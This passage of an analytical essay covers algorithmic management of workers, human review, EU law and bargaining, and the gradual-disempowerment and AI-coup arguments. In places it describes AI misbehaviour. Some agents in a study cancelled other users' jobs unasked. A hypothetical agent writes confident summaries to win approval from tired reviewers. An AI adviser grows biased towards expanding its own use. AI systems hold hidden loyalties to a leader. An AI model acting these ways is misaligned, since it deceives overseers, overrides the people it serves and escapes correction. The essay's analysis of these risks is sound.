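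That conclusion has limits. The group had funding from a Google initiative and interviewed large companies willing to discuss their experiments. The interviews ended before the agents of 2026 arrived. A person who checks each draft has plenty of influence over the result, but may have much less when an agent completes fifty steps and presents only the last.

AI did spread expertise at some of these companies. Brokers at a commercial property firm had to ask a technical team whenever they wanted market data, and the firm set out to let them ask an AI tool in ordinary English instead. A mechanical engineer who had been treated rudely in online programming forums used AI to write the code for prototypes. As in Garicano's theory, people can make more decisions without going to somebody else when answers are easier to get.

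The same tool can also give managers information about their staff. A large retailer gave shop staff a chatbot so that they could answer customers' questions without finding a manager. Staff also asked it about their insecurities at work and their relations with colleagues, which the developers hadn't expected. The chatbot gave staff some independence on the shop floor, but it also showed managers worries that employees might never have told them. A human supervisor would have had to earn employees' trust to learn of them.

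### Agents that act for workers

Workers can use agents of their own. The courier on the Friday evening shift had forty seconds to judge an offer of €5.20. An agent on the courier's phone could use records of earlier trips to estimate three minutes to the restaurant, eleven minutes of waiting at a slow kitchen and twelve minutes to the customer. At 26 minutes in total, the offer would pay €12 an hour, less than the €16.40 an hour from a €4.10 offer for a fifteen-minute trip. If couriers pooled their records, the agent could make the same estimate for every kitchen in the city. The courier would have the estimate before the offer expired, whereas the Uber drivers' data requests took two years to produce results.

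An agent could also compare a worker's payslips with the hours worked, search for better jobs or draft an appeal. Some of this has begun. The Next Web mentions job candidates who send AI avatars to interviews that other AI avatars conduct. But this shows only that people use such tools, not that they benefit, and candidates who all use them may gain no advantage over one another.

A platform can respond to couriers' agents by banning outside software from its app or by withholding data. An agent can't calculate Uber's share of a fare, for example, if Uber never discloses the fare. Using an agent may also reveal the lowest pay a courier will accept. That minimum is hard to find when people choose offers themselves, because their choices depend partly on mood. But if an agent accepts every offer of €12 an hour or more, the platform can vary its offers until it finds the threshold, then pay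 €12.

Separate agents can also interfere with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had their own agent with groups in which one agent served everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement, and tested up to five recent models. The users wanted different things from a resource that couldn't satisfy them all, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the share of the best possible result, and the third shows how often the clinic saw an urgent patient in time and also rebooked the patient who lost their slot.

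| What the users shared | Separate agents that could communicate | One shared agent | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than one shared agent in groups of four and eight |
| A queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| A clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. Separate agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message was in that agent's context in only about half to two thirds of cases.

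Agents also failed by doing nothing or by interfering with others' work. When groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

The best fixes gave the group a leader or clear instructions. For the group orders, adding a check that stopped an agent from paying before it had read its messages made 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 45.5% when the researchers just reran them. Separate agents therefore don't have to perform badly, but somebody has to provide the leader, the instructions or the check. In a workplace, the employer usually controls the system where the agents meet.

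The experiments fit better with workers sharing one agent that bargains for all of them, much as a union does, than with workers letting their employer's agent act for everybody. Paliskara and colleagues used an agent with no interests of its own, built in sensible compromises, and mostly judged results by the group's total. An employer's agent might fit forty people's shifts together better than forty separate agents could, but the employer would decide how much it matters that a parent misses the school run. Pay is harder still, because each extra pound for the workers comes from the company.

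### Managing people or replacing them

An agent such as Luna takes over a manager's work and leaves the other work to people. AI can also take over that other work, leaving fewer people to manage. Discussions of AI at work often fail to distinguish these two changes, partly because both can happen in the same industry.

British call centres use AI to score their workers, while Italian unions fear that AI will replace call-centre workers. Il Sole 24 Ore reports on Callmat, a company in the southern city of Matera that handles customer calls for the telecoms firm TIM. More than 340 workers there are on reduced hours, and unions expect job losses by the end of 2026. The unions see automation as the main new threat to the whole sector and could call a general strike. *Call center e IA, il primo settore che l'algoritmo svuota* (Cavalli, 2026) describes women in part-time jobs as the most exposed,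 and notes that Spain has required companies to provide a human operator while Italy has put off a decision.

Workers managed by AI may lose discretion and privacy, but the company still needs them to turn up. They can therefore still use the tactics described in earlier sections, from switching off an app together to negotiating limits on tracking data. Workers replaced by AI have no score to dispute and no work to withhold, so labour loses bargaining power mainly through replacement. A rule that lets workers challenge their scores would not help the staff at Callmat, and Spain's requirement of a human operator doesn't prevent a company from scoring every call that operator takes.

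Confusing the two can also lead people to misread evidence. Suppose a call centre has 80 people on routine enquiries, who rate their discretion at 2 out of 10, and 20 people on difficult complaints, who rate theirs at 7. The average is 3. If AI then takes over the routine enquiries, a survey of the remaining staff will show an average of 7, although nobody has gained discretion and 80 people have lost their jobs.

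## Whether human review, law and bargaining keep control in human hands

When Luna recommended dismissing an employee, people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. Human review means a person examines an automated decision and has the power to change it. Companies often promise it, and lawmakers increasingly require it, because it keeps formal authority with a person. Whether the reviewer also has real authority depends on the conditions they work under.

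### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 240 courier accounts a day for possible fraud, and one employee has eight hours to review them. That leaves two minutes per account, which is hardly enough to read the courier's trip records, let alone hear the courier's side. Even an employee with excellent judgement and full power to reinstate couriers could end up approving nearly every flag.

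Reviewers need more than time, and a single missing condition can make the others useless.

| What the reviewer needs | How it fails | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Cases arrive faster than anyone can read them | Whether complicated cases take longer than simple ones |
| Information | The reviewer sees a score but not the evidence or the worker's explanation | Whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake |
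| Competence | The reviewer has never done the work, or stopped years ago | Whether reviewers notice obvious mistakes |
| Authority | Only somebody else can change the outcome | Whether reviewers have ever reversed a decision |
| No penalty for disagreeing | A manager rewards speed or counts reversals against the reviewer | Whether people who often disagree keep their jobs and bonuses |

### How often reviewers change the outcome

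Some reviewers almost never overrule the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The clerks had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and tended to assume the computer was objective.

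At a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. Staff also had information of their own from hearing the caller.

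Decisions that workers dispute may be wrong much more often than the Polish figure suggests. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and platforms later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, a proper check beforehand would probably have prevented many of these deactivations, and workers who get their accounts back have already lost income.

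A company can learn more about whether human review works by planting cases it knows to be wrong than by counting reversals. Reversals may be rare because the software is rarely wrong, and frequent reversals may themselves be mistakes, as the recruiters who overruled a hiring test showed. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 recommended dismissals and rightly reverse 20. The company has also added 50 invented cases with known errors, and the reviewers catch 10 of them, or 20%. If real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the 20 reversals are also about 20% of the real errors, which means the software made about 100 wrongful recommendations and reviewers missed about 80 of them.

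Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concludes that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies can make matters worse, because they reassure the public about faulty software and let agencies and vendors blame whoever approved its decisions. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan before it goes ahead.

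The Allegheny study suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic about reviewers who have their own source of information. Green's proposal would still be useful in their case, because it would make the organisation prove that review works. At present, workers usually have to prove that it doesn't.

### When agents produce more than people can check

AI agents make review harder because they take many steps and may ask for approval at several of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. They also get out of practice, so the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of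 automation" in 1983. For example, a manager who lets an agent write every appraisal for three years may no longer know the team well enough to notice an unfair one.

The problem grows with the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

Reviewers' fatigue could also affect how agents behave. If a developer trains an agent using approvals as a sign of success, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers approve quickly. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop rather than something they have observed.

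Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies. Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. Employers could limit the number of actions that need approval, rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. Some of the proposals would extend algorithmic management to the reviewers. For example, a company could track whether reviewers spend less and less time on each case, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it could later use the same data to evaluate their performance.

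One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate the page it returns, while those using an agent have to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This is a real difference, but their evidence of lost skills comes largely from other settings, such as programming, essay writing and older forms of automation. A study that followed supervisors for several years after they began managing people through agents would be more convincing.

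Careful review is also expensive, so reviewers have to choose which cases to examine. A right to contest decisions helps because workers often know when a score is wrong and have a reason to object. But they can only use that right if they know they have it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

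### A court examines Uber's reviewers

That right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Because of the word "solely", a company can defend itself by showing that a human was involved.

Uber tried this defence against four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts it had closed over alleged fraud. It claimed that its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case after the software flagged it. A lower court accepted the argument, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court explains. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

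The court looked at what the reviewers actually did. According to the AI Incident Database, they decided remotely and gave the drivers no chance to be heard, and their qualifications were unclear. The court also had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after an initial warning and a temporary block. This test was sensible because a reviewer who never hears from the driver knows little beyond what the software recorded, and a team that never reinstates anybody may not be exercising any judgement.

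In two linked court cases, drivers asked Uber and Ola Cabs for information about their systems. The court treated several decisions as automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices and scoring drivers for the probability of fraud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that drivers therefore had a right to learn the logic behind these decisions and to get a meaningful human review if they objected. Eurofound adds that the companies couldn't use trade secrets to justify withholding information relevant to an explanation.

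The drivers then had to go back to court to make Uber comply. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to provide the required information, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

The Dutch data protection authority took up a related complaint from 171 French drivers. In August 2026 it fined Uber about €825 million for automatically deactivating accounts between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

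The authority says that Uber has since stopped the violations, so enforcement may have changed the company's behavior. But the fine came six years after the original complaint, which CNIL, the French data protection regulator, dates to 2020 in *Automated decisions* (2026). The law could also become weaker. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may sometimes let software decide alone even if a human could have made the decision.

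### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives people who work through apps more specific rights. Platforms must tell them which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these systems use and which criteria matter most. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker objects, the platform must review the decision and reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it can't, pay compensation.

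The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have competence, training and the authority to override it, and it bars platforms from punishing them for doing so. Platforms must have enough staff for this work, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for each case, so a platform that allowed two minutes per account might still claim to comply.

These protections cover self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms must consult employees' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them. More workers could qualify as employees, because the directive presumes employment when a platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. It also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and requires them to give workers a private channel to talk to one another.

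The 27 EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four did so on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian news report). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had some of the rules in place. On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws.

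A courier generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains its rules. In most of the EU, couriers therefore still depend on the GDPR and whatever protection their own country already provided. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in writing a directive into national law. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers.

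### What ordinary employees can rely on

The warehouse picker who gets a warning for working below 85% of the site's average doesn't work through a platform, so the directive doesn't apply. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions may not apply either, because a supervisor sends the warning. The EU's AI Act classifies some systems for managing employees as high-risk and requires human oversight and transparency for them. But a fixed rule that compares one number with another may not count as AI. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules.

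Employers also have more time to comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in employment, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The Commission plans to address some of these gaps in a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to make employers suspend harmful systems. They also want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, which would help the picker whose warning depends on a vendor's default setting. The Commission had not adopted the proposal by 30 November 2026, although its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu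 hoped it would in early December. Adoption would only begin the legislative process. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to go from proposal to law, and governments then had another two years to apply it.

California instead regulates warehouse quotas directly. Since January 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to tell workers in writing what quotas they must meet and what happens if they miss them. Workers can request their own speed data, and employers may not enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon later passed similar laws.

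In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for not giving workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it judged workers against the rest of their site. The picker's 85% threshold is relative in much the same way, so nobody can write down next week's figure in advance.

A law limiting quotas can protect workers from a quota that a human reviewer would otherwise have to enforce. But California employers can still set a punishing pace as long as they leave time for breaks.

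### Bargaining over the software

Workers have more influence over the rules when their employer needs their agreement. LogisticsCorp's works council could insist on protection for individuals because, under German law, only an arbitration board could have overridden its refusal. UPS drivers won similar protection through their union. Both agreements limited what managers could do with information they already had, which a right to be informed would not have done.

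Consultation is weaker because an employer can listen to workers and then ignore them. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it, and that collective bargaining should cover the system's introduction and design. Changes are also easier to make early. Before signing a contract, a company can choose another vendor or ask the vendor to leave out a feature, but a year later the same request may mean retraining hundreds of staff.

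Consultation can still be worthwhile. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains from new technology. But three firms are too few to show how often this would happen elsewhere. German managers also know that a works council can withhold its agreement to some systems, so they may take consultation more seriously than managers in other countries.

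Software can also penalise the collective action that gives workers bargaining power. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced couriers' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. The system did not distinguish between reasons for absence, so it penalised strikers without a manager having to identify them.

An agreement on how software scores calls doesn't help workers whose calls go to a chatbot, so a call-centre union would also have to bargain over staffing.

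### Platforms that workers own

Workers who own a platform can decide on its rules themselves. *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network of small delivery platforms that would share a technical standard called OpenCourier. Each platform could be a workers' co-operative, a local business or a single courier. Small local platforms already exist across the United States, but they often rent software that is expensive and hard to adapt, and each has to find its own customers.

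OpenCourier would let these platforms exchange information and use compatible software. Couriers could find the platforms through a directory, which a union or local government might run. They could state preferences, such as a weight limit, and take their delivery history to another platform. In one of the paper's imagined examples, a courier with a bad shoulder joins a co-operative that assigns lighter loads, and also joins a second platform to earn more when the shoulder feels better. Because couriers could leave easily, platforms would have to treat them well to keep them.

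A platform in the network would also have to enter a reason whenever it deactivated a courier. Software can enforce this by rejecting an empty field, but it can't check whether the reason is true or useful. A platform could enter "policy violation" every time. Portable records could also carry a courier's unfair rating to the next platform.

Liu and colleagues offer a blueprint and hypothetical examples, not results from a working network. They leave open how platforms would settle disputes, keep out dishonest operators and attract enough customers. Ownership wouldn't remove every imbalance of information. A co-operative of 500 couriers might vote on its pay formula, but if only two members understood the software, the others would depend heavily on what those two told them.

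### Who decides after each check

The courier in the opening example lost access to the busy evening slots because a rule restricted every account with an average below 4.65. Human review, law and bargaining would each change a different part of that decision.

| Check | What it could do for the courier | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to inform | Tell the courier about the rule before their average falls | The platform |
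| Symbolic human review | Put a person's name on the restriction | The platform |
| Human review with real authority | Restore the slots because the kitchen caused the delay | The platform |
| A law against restricting accounts on ratings alone | Require other evidence before the courier loses any slots | The platform, within the legal limit |
| A collective agreement | Lower the threshold or remove the penalty | The platform and the couriers |
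| Worker ownership | Abolish the rule | The couriers, or people they appoint |

A duty to inform and symbolic review produce a record of the platform's decision but don't change it. The record can still be valuable, since couriers can't challenge or bargain over a threshold they don't know about. But unless someone has the power to act on it, the record only helps couriers understand why the slots are closed.

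Human review with real authority changes who decides an individual courier's case, which can matter enormously to that courier, but it doesn't change who makes the rule. Suppose a rule wrongly takes slots from 100 couriers a week for delays caused by slow kitchens, and 30 of them appeal. Even a perfect reviewer would help only those 30, and another 100 would lose their slots the following week.

Legal limits, bargaining and ownership can change the rule for everyone, including the 70 who never appealed. The evidence is strongest for legal limits and collective agreements, because employers already have to comply with them. Worker ownership would transfer the most control, but OpenCourier is still untested.

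Human review could have more influence over rules if repeated reversals forced a company to change them. The Platform Work Directive partly does this. At least every two years, platforms must involve workers' representatives in evaluating the effects of their automated decisions. If they find a high risk of discrimination or violations of workers' rights, they must act, which may mean changing the system or switching it off.

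## What the workplace evidence implies for gradual disempowerment

Workers have won limits on management software where somebody had power over their employer, such as a court that could fine it or a union that could stop its vans. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, people could lose most of this power as companies and governments stop needing them.

### The argument step by step

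Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, but that nothing guarantees this. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes able to do most of what these people do, and competition rewards organisations that delegate to it.
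3. Organisations then rely less on people. People lose deliberate means of influence, such as strikes and boycotts, and also the influence they had simply by taking part.
4. Human oversight can't make up for the loss, because AI works too fast, on too large a scale and in too complicated a way for people to follow.
5. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so people can't count on one of them to correct the others.

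Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even die out. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys an instruction.

The influence people have by taking part in an institution's work is easy to miss. A police officer can refuse an order, and an official can apply a harsh rule leniently. The Amazon managers who believed a worker rather than the scanner had the same kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens to one that lives on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

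"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them. After a long period of AI-driven growth, it produces 1,000 units and people decide how to use 120. They can buy a third more than before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 12%.

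In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. If AI operations bid up the prices of land, energy and food until everything people need costs three times as much, their 120 units buy only what 40 used to.

Politics could change in similar ways. Under relative disempowerment, politicians would still vote on laws but rely on AI to draft and explain them. Under absolute disempowerment, citizens would live by rules they can't understand without AI, in a state that treats them as a nuisance.

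Satisfaction surveys would probably miss relative disempowerment. Many of the drivers Cameron studied liked their work although they had no say in the fare, and people in general could be just as content with an economy they no longer directed.

### Where employers needed their workers

Evidence from workplaces supports the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. American personnel departments grew mainly when workers had bargaining power, and a delivery company in Delhi raised pay after its couriers went on strike.

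But an employer can need labour in general without needing any particular worker. Freelance platforms with three contractors for every client can close contractors' accounts freely. Midvale needed machinists but cut their piece rates anyway, and the machinists protected themselves only by agreeing among themselves to work slowly. Being needed seems to protect workers who are hard to replace or who act together, while other workers may get little even from an institution that depends entirely on workers.

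### Whether competition forces companies to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to those that give AI more authority. Taxes and regulation also favour AI because they fall more heavily on human labour. If a worker costs €20 an hour in wages and €6 in social contributions, an employer saves €4 an hour by using AI that does the same job for €22, even though the AI costs more than the wage.

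The evidence is mixed on whether firms that delegate more outcompete those that delegate less. UPS had a strong reason to measure its drivers' work closely, because small time savings were worth millions of dollars to it. However, most American firms survived for decades without Taylor's complete system, and the spare-parts chain earned more when its merchants adjusted the forecasts than it did with automation alone. Delegating more therefore did not always give firms an advantage, at least with the methods and software of the time.

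The merchants keep their advantage only while they have useful knowledge that the software lacks. More capable AI will probably have access to more of that knowledge, so the premise could become truer than past evidence suggests. It will probably hold sooner in call centres, where a company can compare costs per call every day, than in work whose results take years to appear.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may act on existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. The workplace evidence fits this claim well. Employers have long wanted to find idle minutes and pay no more than necessary, and software lets them do both much more precisely.

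### Managed workers can still stop work

Most research on algorithmic management concerns people who still do the work and can therefore refuse to do it. Evidence that software reduces their discretion doesn't show that companies rely on them less. An employer may watch workers closely because it relies on them so much.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing workers, which affects their leverage differently. Suppose a call centre with 100 workers answers 5,000 calls a day and earns £10 a call. The workers want a rise of £2,000 a year each and threaten a five-day strike.

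| | Workers | Revenue the strike would cost | Cost of the rise for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer every call | 100 | £250,000 | £200,000 |
| A chatbot takes 80% of calls | 20 | £50,000 | £40,000 |
| In a strike, the chatbot can also cover three quarters of the remaining calls | 20 | £12,500 | £40,000 |

These figures leave out the wages the company saves during a strike. In the first two rows, the strike costs the company more than the rise does, so it has a reason to settle. The 20 workers who remain after the chatbot arrives each have as much leverage as before, but the other 80 have lost theirs. In the last row, the company can wait out the strike because it no longer needs the remaining workers that week, even though they still do the same job.

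Algorithmic management may also make it easier to replace workers with AI. AI agents can already do a lot but are not reliable enough for many jobs. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) expects that most ways of making them reliable will involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. The driverless-taxi company Waymo first deployed its cars, with safety drivers, in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was predictable. Driving there gave it the data it needed to handle harder conditions, and by June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver.

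A warehouse that has divided picking into scans, or a call centre that has scored every conversation, may have made that work easier for AI to take over. Skan AI does this deliberately by observing office staff to build agents. But the workplace studies didn't track whether employers who managed people with software later replaced them with it, so they can't show how often that happens.

### Jobs that employers never filled

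Hiring figures are closer to a test of whether employers need fewer people. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, published *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). According to the report, America has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing along its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

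The researchers attribute the missing workers to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. This matters for workers' leverage, because someone a company never hired can't strike, appeal against a score or vote in a works council election.

Beginners may be losing the most. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed. If such jobs normally made up 20% of postings, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The decline is small, but it fits what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which companies that expect AI to take over a task stop training people to do it, and later have fewer people who could do it or check the AI's work.

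The study can't establish that AI is the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The gap of 1.5 million also depends heavily on the trend they chose. If other factors would have slowed white-collar employment growth by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019, there would be no gap.

One of the publishers, RAISE US, also has a stake in the subject. It started with more than $500 million for education, training and related programmes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). RAISE US has a reason to draw attention to the problem it works on, and some of its partners sell the technology that may be causing it.

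*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A general slowdown should hurt graduates of every subject, so losses among the most exposed are more suggestive of an AI effect than a national decline would be. But higher interest rates may also have done the most harm to the employers that usually hire these graduates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly in merged roles and in jobs that companies choose not to fill. It considers the effects so far more nuanced than an imminent "jobs apocalypse".

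Together, these findings are moderate evidence that some employers have begun to need fewer new office workers. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, American employers would still depend on nearly 32 million white-collar workers.

Workers whom AI can't replace can also lose bargaining power if they have fewer other jobs to go to. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, who argues that tight job markets let workers demand better pay and conditions. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments.

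This proposal partly addresses a problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise about redistribution. People who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so the payments protect their income but not their influence. A paid carer at least does something that other people need. But if the government funds the job out of AI revenue, the carer still depends on the government's willingness to keep funding it.

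### A small group with a loyal AI workforce

When workers lose control, other humans may still have it. The people who chose the courier's 4.65 threshold can still change it, and people at Uber have rewritten its pricing. The workplace evidence therefore shows power concentration much more clearly than it shows humans in general losing control.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme form of power concentration in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. If enough of them refused, they could stop the attempt. Advanced AI could do all these jobs, so a small group might seize power without anyone else's consent.

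"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader rather than to the law. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a loyalty that others fail to detect and that passes to later versions. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The paper proposes safeguards including training AI to refuse to help with coups, searching for hidden loyalties and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems.

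"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson et al.) and "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) share the premise that leaders treat people better when they need them. They differ over who is in charge once AI has replaced those people. After a coup, a few humans are in charge, while at the end of gradual disempowerment no human is. A courier might have no say in either case, but the difference matters for prevention. AI that reliably obeys its owner would help a small group keep control and would not protect everyone else from that group.

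The workplace record shows that people who control a system can use it to reduce their dependence on those who might object. A company that assigns orders by formula, for example, no longer needs six dispatchers to agree with its policy. The record doesn't show that executives are moving towards a coup. Uber's managers control prices and accounts in one industry, but they have no army, and they lose court cases and pay fines.

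### How executives could lose control too

Human review of individual decisions often fails because reviewers lack time, information or authority, which supports the premise that oversight can't keep pace. But executives can control a policy without checking every decision, as long as they can tell whether the system is doing what they want.

They could lose this ability through a series of sensible choices. Suppose an executive and an AI adviser both judge whether proposals will benefit the company. The adviser is right 95% of the time and the executive 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23% of all proposals, with the adviser right on 19% and the executive right on 4%. The adviser is therefore right in about 83% of their disagreements, so the executive does best by always deferring to the adviser.

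At this point the executive has lost little, because the adviser still serves the company. But suppose the adviser's judgement later becomes biased towards proposals that expand its own use, so that it is right only 75% of the time. The executive would now make better decisions alone, but keeps approving the advice because past disagreements usually turned out to be the executive's mistakes. Only an independent measure of results would reveal the change.

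Such measures can disappear for ordinary reasons. The company may cut the middle managers who used to bring news from the sites, and the AI may write the reports that executives use to judge it. Experienced staff may retire when the company has hired few beginners to replace them. An executive who spends a week investigating each proposal may look slow if a competitor approves similar ones in minutes.

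A ruler who took power with AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. The ruler would have replaced the officials and officers who might have refused an order, leaving few people who could check what the AI was doing. Concentrating power could therefore lead to all humans losing control, especially if the AI had aims of its own.

A company could stop well before this. It could keep analysts who don't use the system, send executives to visit sites, and regularly run part of the business without AI. Whether companies will pay for this is uncertain, and the workplace studies contain much less evidence about executives than about the people they manage.

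### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe many positive feedback loops, in which one loss of influence causes another. Jedlička argues that they leave out negative feedback, in which growing harm prompts a stronger response that reduces it.

People respond to what they believe a technology is doing, so the public may demand limits on AI even if it wrongly blames AI for layoffs caused by bad business decisions. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them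 organise.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries start from different institutions. The EU has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Fear of advanced AI could also change how it is developed before it arrives, a turning point Jedlička calls a "social singularity". The idea of gradual disempowerment has begun to reach a wider public, for example through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* in October 2026.

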